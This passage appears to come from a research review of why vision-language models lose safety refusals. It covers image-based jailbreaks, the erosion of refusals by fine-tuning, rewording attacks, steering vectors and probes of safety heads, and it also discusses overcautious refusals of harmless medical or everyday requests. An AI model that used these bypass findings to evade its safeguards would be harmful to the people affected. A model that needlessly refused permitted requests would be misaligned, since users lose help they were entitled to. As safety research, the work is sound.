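The paper concludes that safety alignment is "not lost but rather obscured" by a bias towards compliance. Its main argument is that a model that can't distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones should refuse both kinds of request at the same rate. With 28.57% refusals in training, its attack success rate (ASR) should then be around 70%, and its accuracy on ordinary visual tasks should fall by 15 to 20%. Instead, the ASR fell to 5.6% and accuracy hardly changed, so the refusals must have gone mainly to harmful requests.

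But the model may have learned to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, harmful or not, because its training data taught it to answer prompts from LLaVA's own instruction set and to refuse prompts from elsewhere. FigStep's images of numbered lists, each with the same stock instruction, look very unfamiliar. An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. When the refusals came from the same data as the ordinary answers, so that the source no longer distinguished them, results on the attack tests improved less and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell by about 15%.

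The scoring hides needless refusals, because it checks for a list of refusal phrases and counts any refusal as a success. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score of 5.60% on MM-SafetyBench means it answered 94 of 1,680 requests. Of these requests, 708 belong to the five milder categories, such as financial advice and health consultation. Even if all 94 answers were in those categories, the model refused at least 614 of the 708, or 87%. Two of the paper's own examples of successful defence are refusals to say what might cause a persistent headache and fever, and to list signs of arthritis. A model that could again tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have little reason to refuse either. The model may have refused them because it was trained to refuse medical questions.

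The results on plain text support the paper better. After the medical training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 13 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions and only 4 more of the 250 safe ones. Its $d'$, which is higher when a model separates safe from unsafe questions better, rose from 2.10 to 2.22. The measure also rose for LLaVA-1.5-13B (2.30 to 2.62) and Yi-VL (1.45 to 1.68), but fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT (1.84 to 1.75). The training had shown these models nothing harmful, so they must already have had whatever they used to tell the questions apart. We would expect this result if a habit of answering had outweighed refusal, although visual tuning had done far less damage to refusals on text.

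The study lacks two controls that would help settle whether tuning erased the refusals to picture inputs or a habit of answering outweighs them. One is harmless requests in exactly the format of the attacks. The other is a VLM whose backbone never learned to refuse. If 2,000 medical refusals lowered its ASR just as much, the result would not be evidence of a hidden alignment.

Training on harmful examples doesn't guarantee that a model can tell harmful questions from safe ones either. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025; Michigan State University, National University of Singapore and Cisco) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after tuning on VLGuard mixed with ordinary data. The attack success rate on VLGuard's unsafe questions had dropped from 64.25% to 0.23%. Small wording changes that preserved the meaning raised it to 24.66%, or 54.98% with three attempts per question. Other small changes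 made the model refuse 91.76% of VLGuard's safe questions, up from 4.48%. Even without rewording, its refusal rate on SPA-VL questions that the study counts as safe had risen from 14.72% to 68.68% after tuning.

Chen and colleagues trace this to the dataset, where certain words occur mostly in questions the model must refuse and others mostly in questions it must answer. When they masked such words, the probability of a refusal changed as expected. So models trained on VLGuard learn, in part, to link phrasing with refusal, which may explain why removing its harmful pictures made so little difference in the Beijing experiments.

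One of their alternative treatments, which scrambles the model's internal response to unsafe data, shows the opposite weakness in scoring. It cut the ASR to 1.29%, but the model refused only 4.75% of the unsafe questions, and nearly all its other replies were irrelevant. A phrase list would have scored about 95% of its replies as unsafe.

### The same damage in text models

Tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found, which raises the same question of whether the refusals are erased or outweighed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions with answers. The model's ASR on a set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Versions with extra safety training started at 0% and rose to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

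The team then measured something close to the margin $m(x)$ by comparing, at each layer, how strongly the hidden state favoured words that open a refusal and words that open an answer. In the tuned model the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the answering signal grew earlier and ended up higher, which is consistent with refusal being outweighed.

Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the margin. This result is far from proof that the final layer is the main cause, though they treat it as such. The model computes its first word almost directly from that hidden state, so copying it would bring back the refusal wherever in the network the damage arose.

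The repair data are more informative. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of tuning on 100 harmless ones, and 50 reversed the effect of tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology, without changing any weights, cut the ASR of one extra-safe version from 59.6% to 2.1%. Because such small interventions restored refusals, these results favour a habit of answering over erasure. They would be more convincing with a check for overcaution, since ten examples may also be enough to teach a model to refuse harmless requests, and the tests of knowledge and reading run after the repair wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

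The tuning changed more than the model's final choice to answer or refuse. The tuned Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training also harmed its general performance. With LoRA on the same 100 examples, the ASR was only 2.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning displaces the internal directions associated with refusal, especially in the middle-to-late layers. A displaced signal can still work, but it is too simple to say that tuning leaves the refusal mechanism untouched and only adds a habit of answering.

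The content of the examples also matters. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained text models to answer harmless prompts that the models had at first refused. This weakened their refusal of harmful requests far more than ordinary harmless data did, but only under certain conditions. The model initially refused similar shares of the prompts in two versions of the data (91% and 94%), but after training, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 69% with one version and 5% with the other. The version that led to the 5% rate let the model learn a narrow rule for ignoring whatever had triggered the refusals, whereas the other seems to have forced it to become more willing to answer in general.

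On this account, LLaVA's instruction data should do only modest damage, because Vicuna would have refused few of those questions. But a text-only chatbot asked about a picture will often apologise and explain that it can't see images. Visual tuning has to train that reply away, and may weaken other apologies too. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by measuring how often the backbone apologises before tuning.

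### VLMs that learn to reason at length

Developers have also tuned finished VLMs to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both the tuned model and the base model it is compared with accept images, so any loss of safety comes from the tuning, not from adding vision.

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; National University of Singapore, University of Science and Technology of China and Nanyang Technological University) compared five reasoning models with the four VLMs they came from. The overall attack success rate was 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for their bases. For illegal activities, it was under 3% for Qwen2.5-VL and over 50% for its descendant R1-Onevision. The reasoning models were still about 26 points worse when judged by their final answers alone, so the difference isn't only due to harmful reasoning.

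The study tested harmful requests both as plain text and with the harmful content moved into an image. Averaging its harm scores (0 to 5) over ten MM-SafetyBench categories shows where safety declined.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Text: base → reasoning | Image: base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
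| Mulberry | Qwen2-VL | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry | LLaVA with Llama 3 | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry | Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In four of the five, tuning reduced safety more on plain text than with images, partly because the scores with images had little room to rise. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 1.5 to 3.6 when the harmful content was moved from text into an image. Tuning the model into R1-Onevision produced the same rise with the harmful content left in the text. Mulberry on Llama-3.2-Vision was the exception, slightly safer than its base model on text but clearly less safe with images.

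*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on five benchmarks. Seven of them could be compared with their base models, and on the three benchmarks that use attacks, their attack success rate was on average 11.53 points higher than that of the base models. LLaVA-CoT's rate rose by 28 to 34 points, while the rate for a version of MM-Eureka built on InternVL2.5 barely changed. On SIUO, where text and picture are risky only in combination, reasoning sometimes helped. Kimi-VL's safety score rose by 10.9 points, but R1-Onevision's fell by 12.6, and the seven models' scores fell by 2.5 points on average.

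Lou and colleagues also replaced the images with captions from a larger VLM. They did this to compare each model's results with and without images, but their figures also show whether the loss of safety from reasoning training depends on an image being present.

| Reasoning model and its base | Rise in ASR on MM-SafetyBench, with images (points) | With captions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.08 | 16.81 |
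| Kimi-VL-Thinking, Kimi-VL | 13.75 | −1.85 |
| LLaVA-CoT, Llama-3.2-Vision | 33.81 | 1.54 |
| MM-Eureka, InternVL2.5-8B | 0.48 | 1.67 |

R1-Onevision lost as much safety with captions as with images, which is consistent with its losses on plain text in the other study. LLaVA-CoT lost a lot of safety with images but almost none with captions. It shares its base, Llama-3.2-Vision, with the Mulberry model that became less safe only with images. Llama-3.2-Vision uses its cross-attention layers only when there is an image, so tuning may have mainly changed how those layers behave, but neither study examined the models' internals.

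A model's written reasoning occasionally shows a habit of answering outweighing a refusal. In examples from Lou and colleagues, a model notes that a request is illegal or dangerous, then calls it hypothetical or educational and answers. They don't say how common this is, and a model's written reasoning may not match what determines its reply. Safety tuning on their own dataset restored much of the lost safety, cutting R1-Onevision's attack success rate on FigStep from 72.2% to 15.8%, but both explanations would predict that improvement.

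### A narrow set of harmful pictures and answers

Tuning can also teach a model harmful behaviour directly. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples that paired faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it ordinary, unrelated questions, and a judge model scored the worst of three replies from 0 (harmless) to 100. The score measures how far bad behaviour spreads, not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

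With LoRA matrices of rank 128 (a higher rank means more trainable weights), the average was 70.71 on questions with images and 41.19 on text alone. At rank 8 it was 39.12 with images and only 1.19 on text. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the picture. (The paper also reports 39.12 for a mixture with 10% harmful data, with an identical margin of error. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the claim that a little harmful data does this much damage needs checking.)

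The harm was also harder to undo than a habit of answering. Tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another domain only lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Guo's text models needed at most 50 examples, though those dealt directly with safety. The rank-8 model had learned its bad behaviour from pictures and showed it almost only when given one. This makes it more plausible that LLaVA could also learn a habit tied to pictures.

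## Failed transfer of refusal from text to images

The failed-transfer explanation holds that the backbone learned to refuse in response to harmful words, that visual training left this reaction intact, and that nothing taught the model to react to a picture of a gun as it reacts to the word. Unlike the explanation that LLaVA learned to answer whenever it gets a picture, this one doesn't assume that visual training taught the model something harmful.

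Half of this idea is older than the paper usually credited with it. In March 2024, Gou and colleagues, at the Southern University of Science and Technology, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, argued that a VLM keeps its backbone's safety on text. But they thought that image features suppress it, which is closer to representation shift. Xu and colleagues, at the Institute of Computing Technology and Huawei, kept the first claim and replaced the second. Their argument has five steps:

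1. The backbone refuses harmful text, and the VLM built on it still does.
2. The same VLM rarely refuses pictures with the same content.
3. A refusal of text begins at particular layers, in response to the hidden states of the harmful words.
4. At those layers, a picture's hidden states don't match those of a caption that describes it.
5. The mismatch is the reason the model doesn't refuse, so training that removes it should extend refusal to pictures.

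Anyone can check the first two steps by running the model. The other steps are about its internals. The last is a causal claim, so it needs much stronger evidence than a measured mismatch.

### The same content as a picture and as a caption

Xu's team collected 20,531 harmful images and tested VLMs on both the images and their captions. On gun content, Qwen-VL-Chat's defence success rate was 86.90% for the captions and 5.72% for the images. Its backbone language model scored 86.42% on the captions.

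By this measure, visual training did not weaken Qwen-VL-Chat's safety on text. The 81-point gap between captions and images must come from the input, because the model's weights are the same in both cases.

Qwen-VL-Chat is a good model for this purpose because it was the exception in the VLSafe test by Gou's team, where harmless photographs made the other four models much less safe. An image by itself evidently doesn't stop most of this model's refusals, so its failure on gun pictures is unlikely to come from a shift that any image would cause. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

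However, a caption already states what matters in a scene, while a model given the picture has to work that out itself. Some of the gap could therefore come from models that overlook the gun or treat it as background.

The scoring also uses an odd definition of safety. In one of the paper's case studies, the model succeeds by declining to describe a man drinking beer, which most users would call an overcautious refusal. The paper applies the same standard to captions and images, so the gap between them is still meaningful, but a score of 5.72% doesn't mean that the model responded dangerously to the other 94% of the pictures.

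An experiment by Gou and colleagues gives the first step some independent support. They took 1,000 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own replies, half of them harmful, and asked VLMs whether each reply was safe. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V were right more than 95% of the time, and adding the image made little difference. So these models can still judge harm in written text with a picture attached. But judging a finished reply is easier than refusing a request before answering it, and the test did not cover harm that only the picture shows.

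### Where a refusal of text begins

To find the layers that matter, Xu's team looked for the point at which apology words surge. A language model normally turns only its last hidden state into words, but researchers can apply the same output matrix $W$ to any earlier layer:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W h^{\ell}).$$

This gives the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at layer $\ell$. For a harmful text prompt, the probability of words such as "sorry" is low in the early layers and then rises sharply. According to Xu, the safety mechanism switches on at the layers where this rise happens.

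Xu and colleagues then blocked attention to the harmful words at those layers, leaving the other words visible. They take the resulting loss of refusals as evidence that the hidden states at these layers play a crucial role in refusal.

The masking supports a stronger conclusion than the surge does because it intervenes on the model. The surge shows where the decision to refuse becomes readable as words, which may be well after the model has made it. If the last token already held the needed information from earlier layers, blocking its attention to the harmful words in later layers would change little. A loss of refusals therefore suggests that the model is still using those words at that depth.

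But hiding the harmful part of a request will make almost any model more willing to answer it. To show that these layers are special, masking the words there has to have a larger effect than masking them over an equal number of other layers. The result also concerns only text, so it doesn't show that a picture has to trigger refusal at the same layers, which the argument assumes.

### Comparing pictures with captions inside the model

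The evidence for the fourth step is the cosine similarity between an image's hidden states and those of its caption. Xu and colleagues find that the two are not well aligned at the layers where refusal begins. They call this a semantic shift, meaning that the image's hidden states don't carry the same meaning as the caption's.

This measurement is reasonable within one model. Comparing similarities across models is much riskier, because hidden states often share a large component that is unrelated to meaning and varies in size between models.

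Take an image with the hidden state $(1,0)$ and a caption with $(0,1)$. They have nothing in common, and their cosine similarity is 0. In another model, the same two states might come with an added component of $(3,3)$, which all inputs share. They become $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, and then

$$\cos = \frac{4\times3+3\times4}{5\times5} = 0.96.$$

The second model looks almost perfectly aligned, even though its image and caption are as unrelated as before. If a VLM with higher similarity also refuses more pictures, the similarity may explain little of the difference. The models also differ in their backbones, training data and how readily they refuse requests in general.

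A fairer comparison would measure how often a picture's own caption is the closest among, for example, a thousand captions. That score has the same meaning in every model, and a common component has little effect on the score because it affects all thousand captions.

### Adding the caption to the picture

The most important experiment tests the fifth step on a finished model. Xu's team took the caption's hidden states, averaged them, and added the average to the hidden states of the image tokens:

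$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \bar c, \qquad \bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k,$$

where $h_i$ belongs to image token $i$ and $c_k$ to word $k$ of the caption. Some refusals came back. The weights hadn't changed and the picture was still there, so the model must have been able to refuse these inputs all along, given the right hidden states.

It's less clear why adding the vector corrected the hidden states. The vector can be written as $\bar c = g + s$, where $g$ is the average over captions of all kinds and $s$ is what is particular to this caption. Adding $g$ moves the image's hidden states towards the region that text occupies, while adding $s$ supplies the information that the picture shows a gun, in a form the model learned from text. Misalignment in the sense of representation shift would be a problem with $g$, whereas $s$ would be the missing part if the picture's content never reached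 the model in usable form.

| Vector added to the image tokens | If distance from text was the obstacle | If harmful content was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's own caption, $g+s$ | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| An average of harmless captions, close to $g$ | Refusals return | No change |
| The part particular to this caption, $s$ | Little change | Refusals return |

The experiment covers only the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The correction that Liu, Shang and colleagues estimated from meaningless images is close to the second row. In Yang's tests on LLaVA-1.5, it gave no net improvement when the harm was in the image, so the missing content seems to matter more than the distance, at least for that model.

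Xu and colleagues may use "misalignment" to mean exactly this failure of a picture to convey the meaning of its caption. If so, the experiment supports them, but it is hard to see how it could have failed. Writing "a man points a gun" into the prompt would also have restored refusals, and nobody would conclude from this that hidden states had been misaligned.

The experiment also lacks a test on harmless pictures. Xiao and colleagues ran such a test two years later with a related vector, the average difference between harmful text that a model refuses and risky image inputs that it answers. In most layers, adding this vector also made Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 more likely to refuse ordinary questions about harmless pictures. A vector taken from harmful text can produce refusals simply by adding a representation of harm, or a tendency to refuse, where there was neither.

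Gou's team ran a similar test using captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned an image, then answered from either the caption alone or the caption and the image together. On VLSafe, 91.8% of its replies were harmless with the caption alone and 85.6% with both. The loss was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image. So an image still weakens refusal somewhat after the model has put its content into words, which failed transfer alone doesn't predict. The method also instructs the model to answer harmlessly, which probably kept both VLSafe figures high.

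### Training pictures to follow text

Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the mismatch during training with a method called text-guided alignment, or TGA. For each training picture, the method retrieves related text from a large collection. The model processes both, and the text's hidden states guide where the picture's should go. Training minimises a sum of two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}.$$

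The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the words of the answer. The second penalises the model when a picture's hidden states are far from those of text with the same meaning. In its simplest form, a penalty of this kind would be

$$\sum_{\ell}\Big[1-\cos\big(\bar h^{\ell}_{\text{image}},\ \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{text}}\big)\Big],$$

which is zero when the average states of picture and text point the same way in every layer. Ordinary training has no such term. A model can learn to describe pictures correctly while it represents them quite differently from text, since the loss depends only on the words it produces.

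TGA differs from ReGap, Yang and colleagues' method, mainly in where it acts. ReGap worked best where visual tokens enter the backbone, while TGA targets hidden states inside it, including the middle layers, where Yang's team didn't apply their penalty. So the two results don't contradict each other.

The training includes no examples of refusing harmful images, so any later refusals of such images should come from what the backbone learned from text. When Xu's team tested this with Mistral-7B, the results varied with the kind of harmful content.

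| Model and input | Defence success rate across kinds of content (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA models, images | About 0–2 |
| TGA, images | 9–31 |
| Mistral backbone, text | 12–52 |

Some refusal clearly transferred from text to images. The backbone's results on text set a rough ceiling, because a model can't transfer refusals it never had. If the lowest and highest figures belong to the same kinds of content in both rows, TGA recovered between 60% and 75% of what the backbone achieved on text. But it still failed on at least 69% of the images in every category. An image filter in the same paper reached 40.22%, higher than TGA in any category.

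Even with a safety-aligned backbone, the defence success rate on images was only 3 to 11%. This supports the idea that refusals of text don't automatically carry over to images.

TGA retrieves text from a collection that included 5,000 harmful texts. This doesn't contradict the claim that the method needs no safety training on images, because a text about violence is not an example of a refusal. But it means that harmful text was available to guide harmful pictures. An ordinary caption collection might describe a picture of a knife attack as "two men in a street", and the guide term would then pull the picture towards that harmless meaning. If TGA works less well without the 5,000 texts, developers may have to collect harmful texts for every kind of harm, and the method would lose part of its advantage.

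TGA has the same ambiguity as the hidden-state addition. Its guide term both brings images closer to text and teaches the model to represent their content as text does. TGA is good evidence that refusals can transfer when training encourages it, but it doesn't show whether distance from text or missing content had prevented the transfer before.

### Whether text safety survives visual training

The finding that Qwen-VL-Chat's refusals of harmful text prompts are intact seems to conflict with the studies of erosion. It contrasts most sharply with the results of Lee and colleagues, at KAIST and NAVER, whose Llama-2-based VLM answered far more harmful text prompts than its backbone did.

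Qwen's backbone scored 86% on the gun captions, which left plenty of room for a drop. Blunt prompts are therefore a weak explanation here, although they can hide a loss of safety, as AdvBench probably did for Vicuna.

We can estimate how large a fall we should have seen by assuming that the strength with which requests trigger refusal follows a normal curve. The function $z$, which we used earlier for the XSTest results, then puts different tests on a common scale.

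| Comparison | Safe replies before → after (%) | Change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen backbone → Qwen-VL-Chat, gun captions | 86.4 → 86.9 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2 → its VLM, SorryBench | 93.5 → 73.8 | −0.88 |
| Llama-2 → its VLM, both text tests | 89.6 → 45.6 | −1.37 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, gun captions → gun images | 86.9 → 5.7 | −2.70 |

If Qwen had shown the loss of refusals that Lee's team measured on SorryBench, its score on the captions would have dropped from 86% to about 59%. With the loss they measured on both tests together, it would have dropped to about 39%, but it didn't drop at all. These estimates would be misleading if nearly all the captions were either flagrantly harmful or entirely innocent, because a moderate loss of refusals would then change few outcomes. Otherwise, the two results really do differ.

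The results most likely differ because the models do. Lee's team tuned a research model on LLaVA's data, whereas Qwen-VL-Chat is a developer's finished chat model. If Qwen-VL-Chat's own training included examples of refusing harmful text, those examples would have preserved or replaced the backbone's tendency to refuse. Tests with captions would then find no weakening of refusal, even if visual training alone had caused some.

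The prompts differ in kind as well as in bluntness. Most of the KAIST prompts use tricks, while captions do not. A model could still react to the word "gun" but no longer resist a story about a fictional gunsmith.

Results also depend on the judge and the prompt template, and the set-up can change them even when two studies score responses in nearly the same way. Lee's team and Zong's team both gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the safe questions from XSTest and looked for refusal phrases. The model refused 68.0% of the questions in Lee's study and 31.6% in Zong's. This 36-point difference has nothing to do with vision, and it is larger than many published estimates of erosion.

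Pantazopoulos and colleagues did find Qwen-VL-Chat less safe than Qwen-Chat, but always with an image attached, so their result doesn't settle the matter.

Text safety survives visual training in some VLMs but not in others, and the paper by Xu's team can't establish that it survives in general. Their explanation requires only that models refuse harmful text much more often than harmful images, which is true even where text safety has eroded severely. The Llama-2-based VLM answered 54.4% of harmful text prompts and 96.2% of the multimodal ones.

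### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Xiao and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the matched test. In their pilot experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B replied safely to 98.3% of requests that stated the harm in the text, but to only 53.3% when the danger depended on the image. The second figure equals the model's score on SIUO, where the risks come from combining text and image and are harder to recognise than a gun. The 45-point gap therefore doesn't come only from moving the same content from text to image.

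Their results on HoliSafe, a benchmark of different combinations of safe and unsafe text and images, are closer to the original comparison. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each model didn't refuse.

| Model | Harmless text, harmful picture | Harmful text, harmless picture | Both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.5 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.7 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.2 | 52.7 | 40.9 |
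| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.8 | 79.6 | 75.7 |

All four models refuse far more often when the harm is in the text than when it is in the picture. The score is based on keywords, so a harmless description of a harmful picture counts as a failure, which overstates the failures in the first column. More surprisingly, the last column shows that when the text is harmful, all four refuse more often if the picture is harmful too. The columns use different requests, so this may be a coincidence, but it would also fit the models getting a signal of harm from the picture that is too weak to cause a refusal alone.

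*Text2VLM* (2025) moved the key words of harmful text prompts into an image, where they appeared as writing. Refusals fell in every model tested. The models also understood the prompts less well in this form, but refusals fell even among the prompts they understood, so poorer understanding can't explain the whole drop. This check was strict because a refusal automatically counted as understanding, so excluding the misunderstood prompts removed only replies that were not refusals and raised the refusal rate.

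In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, refusal transferred no better on average in natively multimodal models than in models built from text-only backbones. When the harmful content moved from text alone to a picture with a neutral instruction, refusals fell by an average of 32 points in the four natively multimodal models and 24 points in the six others. Among the natively multimodal models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4 lost only 5 or 6 points, while the two that reason before they answer lost 48 and 69. How a developer trains a model after pretraining may matter more than whether its pretraining included images from the start.

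Other recent results go against the pattern. *SafeMT* (2025) replaced MM-SafetyBench's images with detailed written descriptions, and every model became safer except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations of several turns, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more cautiously when an image conveyed the risk than when language alone did. The smaller Llama model, with 11 billion parameters, refused less often in the Wuhan test when the harm moved into an image. Size may help, or Meta's safety training on images may have worked better in the larger model. If the training explains the difference, the larger model's good results are not a case of refusal transferring from text.

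In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test of open VLMs, attacks using harmful text succeeded 47.18% of the time on average, nearly 15 points more often than inputs whose harm was mainly in the image. Among the image types, the success rate was 21.21% for plain pictures, 35.49% for images of writing and 40.05% for images that combined the two. Attacks worked more often when the image spelled out the request more clearly, so many of the plain pictures probably failed to convey what the user wanted, and their low success rate doesn't show that the models refuse harmful pictures.

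A model may also refuse a harmful picture without having recognised anything in it, because several recent models refuse more when any image is attached. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that the extra refusals are mainly of harmless requests that sound sensitive, and that adding a blank canvas barely affected refusals of neutral instructions in three of four commercial models. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore count as transfer only if the model refuses them more often than it refuses the same words with an uninformative image.

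The ability to recognize harm, at least, can transfer from one modality to another. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a guard model, which only labels content as safe or unsafe, on three of four modalities and tested it on the fourth. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, was 79.4 on unseen modalities and 81.8 on familiar ones. A chat model, however, learns to produce an answer and must also decide whether to give it.

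### One vector for every picture

Xiao and colleagues also have a modern version of the hidden-state addition, which avoids its main flaw. It uses the difference vector from their test on harmless pictures:

$$v_0 = \mu_{\text{refused text}} - \mu_{\text{answered image inputs}}.$$

They then add $v_0$ at one layer to every input. Because this vector is the same for all pictures, it carries no information about what a particular picture shows, unlike a caption's hidden state. So if the model now refuses risky inputs and still answers harmless ones, it must be distinguishing them using information it has extracted from the picture and the text.

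The team refines the vector by training it while the model's weights stay frozen. One part of the loss works on the model's output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\big[R(x;v_0)-R(x;v)\big]_+ \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid x;v)\big).$$

Here $R$ measures how likely the model is to open with a refusal, and the plus sign means that only positive values count. The first term penalises the new vector $v$ if it makes refusals of risky inputs less likely than $v_0$ did. The second term keeps the model's next-word probabilities for harmless inputs close to what they are without the vector. The full loss weights these terms and adds a similar pair for hidden states in later layers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, with a score for general ability in the last column.

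| Model | Vector | VLSBench | SIUO | FigStep | MM-Vet (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 34.1 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unrefined | 3.9 | 25.1 | 12.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Refined | 1.5 | 19.8 | 8.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 69.4 | 68.9 | 31.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unrefined | 1.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Refined | 3.0 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 62.3 |

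In Qwen3-VL, the unrefined vector produced most of the safety gain without lowering the MM-Vet score. This is stronger evidence than the caption experiment that refusals learned on text can apply to images. It also counts against the strict form of failed transfer, in which the model has no usable representation of the danger in an image. In Gemma, the unrefined vector lowered general ability by almost 7 points, so part of its effect there was probably to make the model more likely to refuse in general.

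The vector doesn't come from text safety alone, since the team needed 300 examples from VLSBench to build and refine it. They also took their harmless examples from MM-Vet, so MM-Vet is a poor test of side effects. Other checks are more reassuring. A vector built from SIUO instead still cut Qwen3-VL's unsafe replies on VLSBench to 3.2%. The model's score on L-Bench, which tests ordinary questions about pictures and wasn't used in training, fell only from 95.1 to 94.0. The share of its SIUO replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, which wouldn't happen if the vector only produced refusals.

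Xiao and colleagues add that the method depends on the model already refusing harmful text reliably. Even with the method, Qwen3-VL still failed to refuse 64% of the harmless questions about harmful pictures in HoliSafe, down from 92%.

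## Whether images reach the components that produce refusals

Xiao and colleagues added the same vector to every input, and Qwen3-VL then refused far more of the risky ones. Since the vector contained nothing about any particular picture, some information about the danger does reach the backbone from the picture itself. That information may still never reach the components that produce refusals of harmful text, and "failed transfer" covers three different situations.

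Under **no contact**, these components respond to a harmful picture exactly as they do to a harmless one. Under **weak contact**, they respond more strongly to the harmful picture, but usually not strongly enough. If $a(x)$ is their combined response to an input $x$, and $\theta$ is the level at which the model refuses, weak contact means that for most harmful pictures

$$a(\text{harmless picture}) < a(\text{harmful picture}) < \theta.$$

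If image refusals depend on a **separate mechanism**, the components that produce text refusals play no role in them. A model without components for refusing images would need new ones.

| Test | No contact | Weak contact | Separate mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the text components | Refusals of pictures don't change | Refusals of pictures fall | Refusals of pictures don't change |
| Strengthen their response | No gain, or refusals of all pictures alike | More refusals, mainly of harmful pictures | No gain, or refusals of all pictures alike |
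| Search for components that matter for pictures | None | The same ones as for text | Different ones |

### Safety heads

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that lets one token draw information from others. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output, taken just before the model wrote its first word, to distinguish harmful MM-SafetyBench prompts from harmless counterparts.

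Probes trained on a tenth of the data were more than 80% accurate for over half of the heads. A probe with that much data can find some difference in almost any head, so the team reduced the training set to as few as two examples. Only a few heads then stayed above 80%, and they did so consistently over 20 random draws. The team calls these the safety heads.

Removing these attention heads makes the model less safe. When the team removed 64 heads, the attack success rate on adversarial images rose from 65.1% to 93.4%, while a score for general ability fell only from 30.8 to 29.3. Removing 16 or 32 heads raised the attack success rate by about 5 points. The scoring relies on a phrase list, and the test didn't compare these heads with randomly chosen ones. The text in these attacks usually states the harmful request too, so the result doesn't show that the heads help the model refuse harmful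 content in images.

LLaVA answered 87.2% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench prompts, although a probe of its safety heads classified 95.4% of all prompts correctly. The information needed to refuse was therefore present in the model before it generated its first word.

### Whether the heads respond to the image or the words

Two of the test sets allow a fairly clean comparison. According to Zheng and colleagues, the harmful and harmless prompts in their version of MM-SafetyBench differ only in the image. In VLGuard, they seem to differ only in the question. LLaVA's reported rates there correspond to 468 harmful answers and 546 harmless ones, each out of 558, which is the number of safe images that come with both a harmless and a harmful question. This suggests that the two groups contain the same images.

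A classifier that sees only the image encoder's output bears this out.

| Source of the signal | MM-SafetyBench, accuracy (%) | VLGuard, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (best of three versions) | 94.0 | 50.0 |
| Safety heads in the language model | 95.4 | 98.4 |

The encoder does no better than guessing on VLGuard, as it must if the pictures are the same. The heads do well on both tests, so they respond to either the image or the words when only that one differs.

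A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench reached 88.6% on VLGuard without further training. It would have been useless there if it had learned only what harmful images look like. Harm in an image and harm in a question therefore seem to look partly alike at these heads, rather than being two unrelated signals that pass through them. This counts against the view that images don't reach the components that produce refusals.

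However, the images in the main tests combine a generated picture with the harmful phrase written out, so the model may have read the phrase and treated it much like a text prompt. The result shows that written words in an image reach the heads, but a photograph of a weapon may not.

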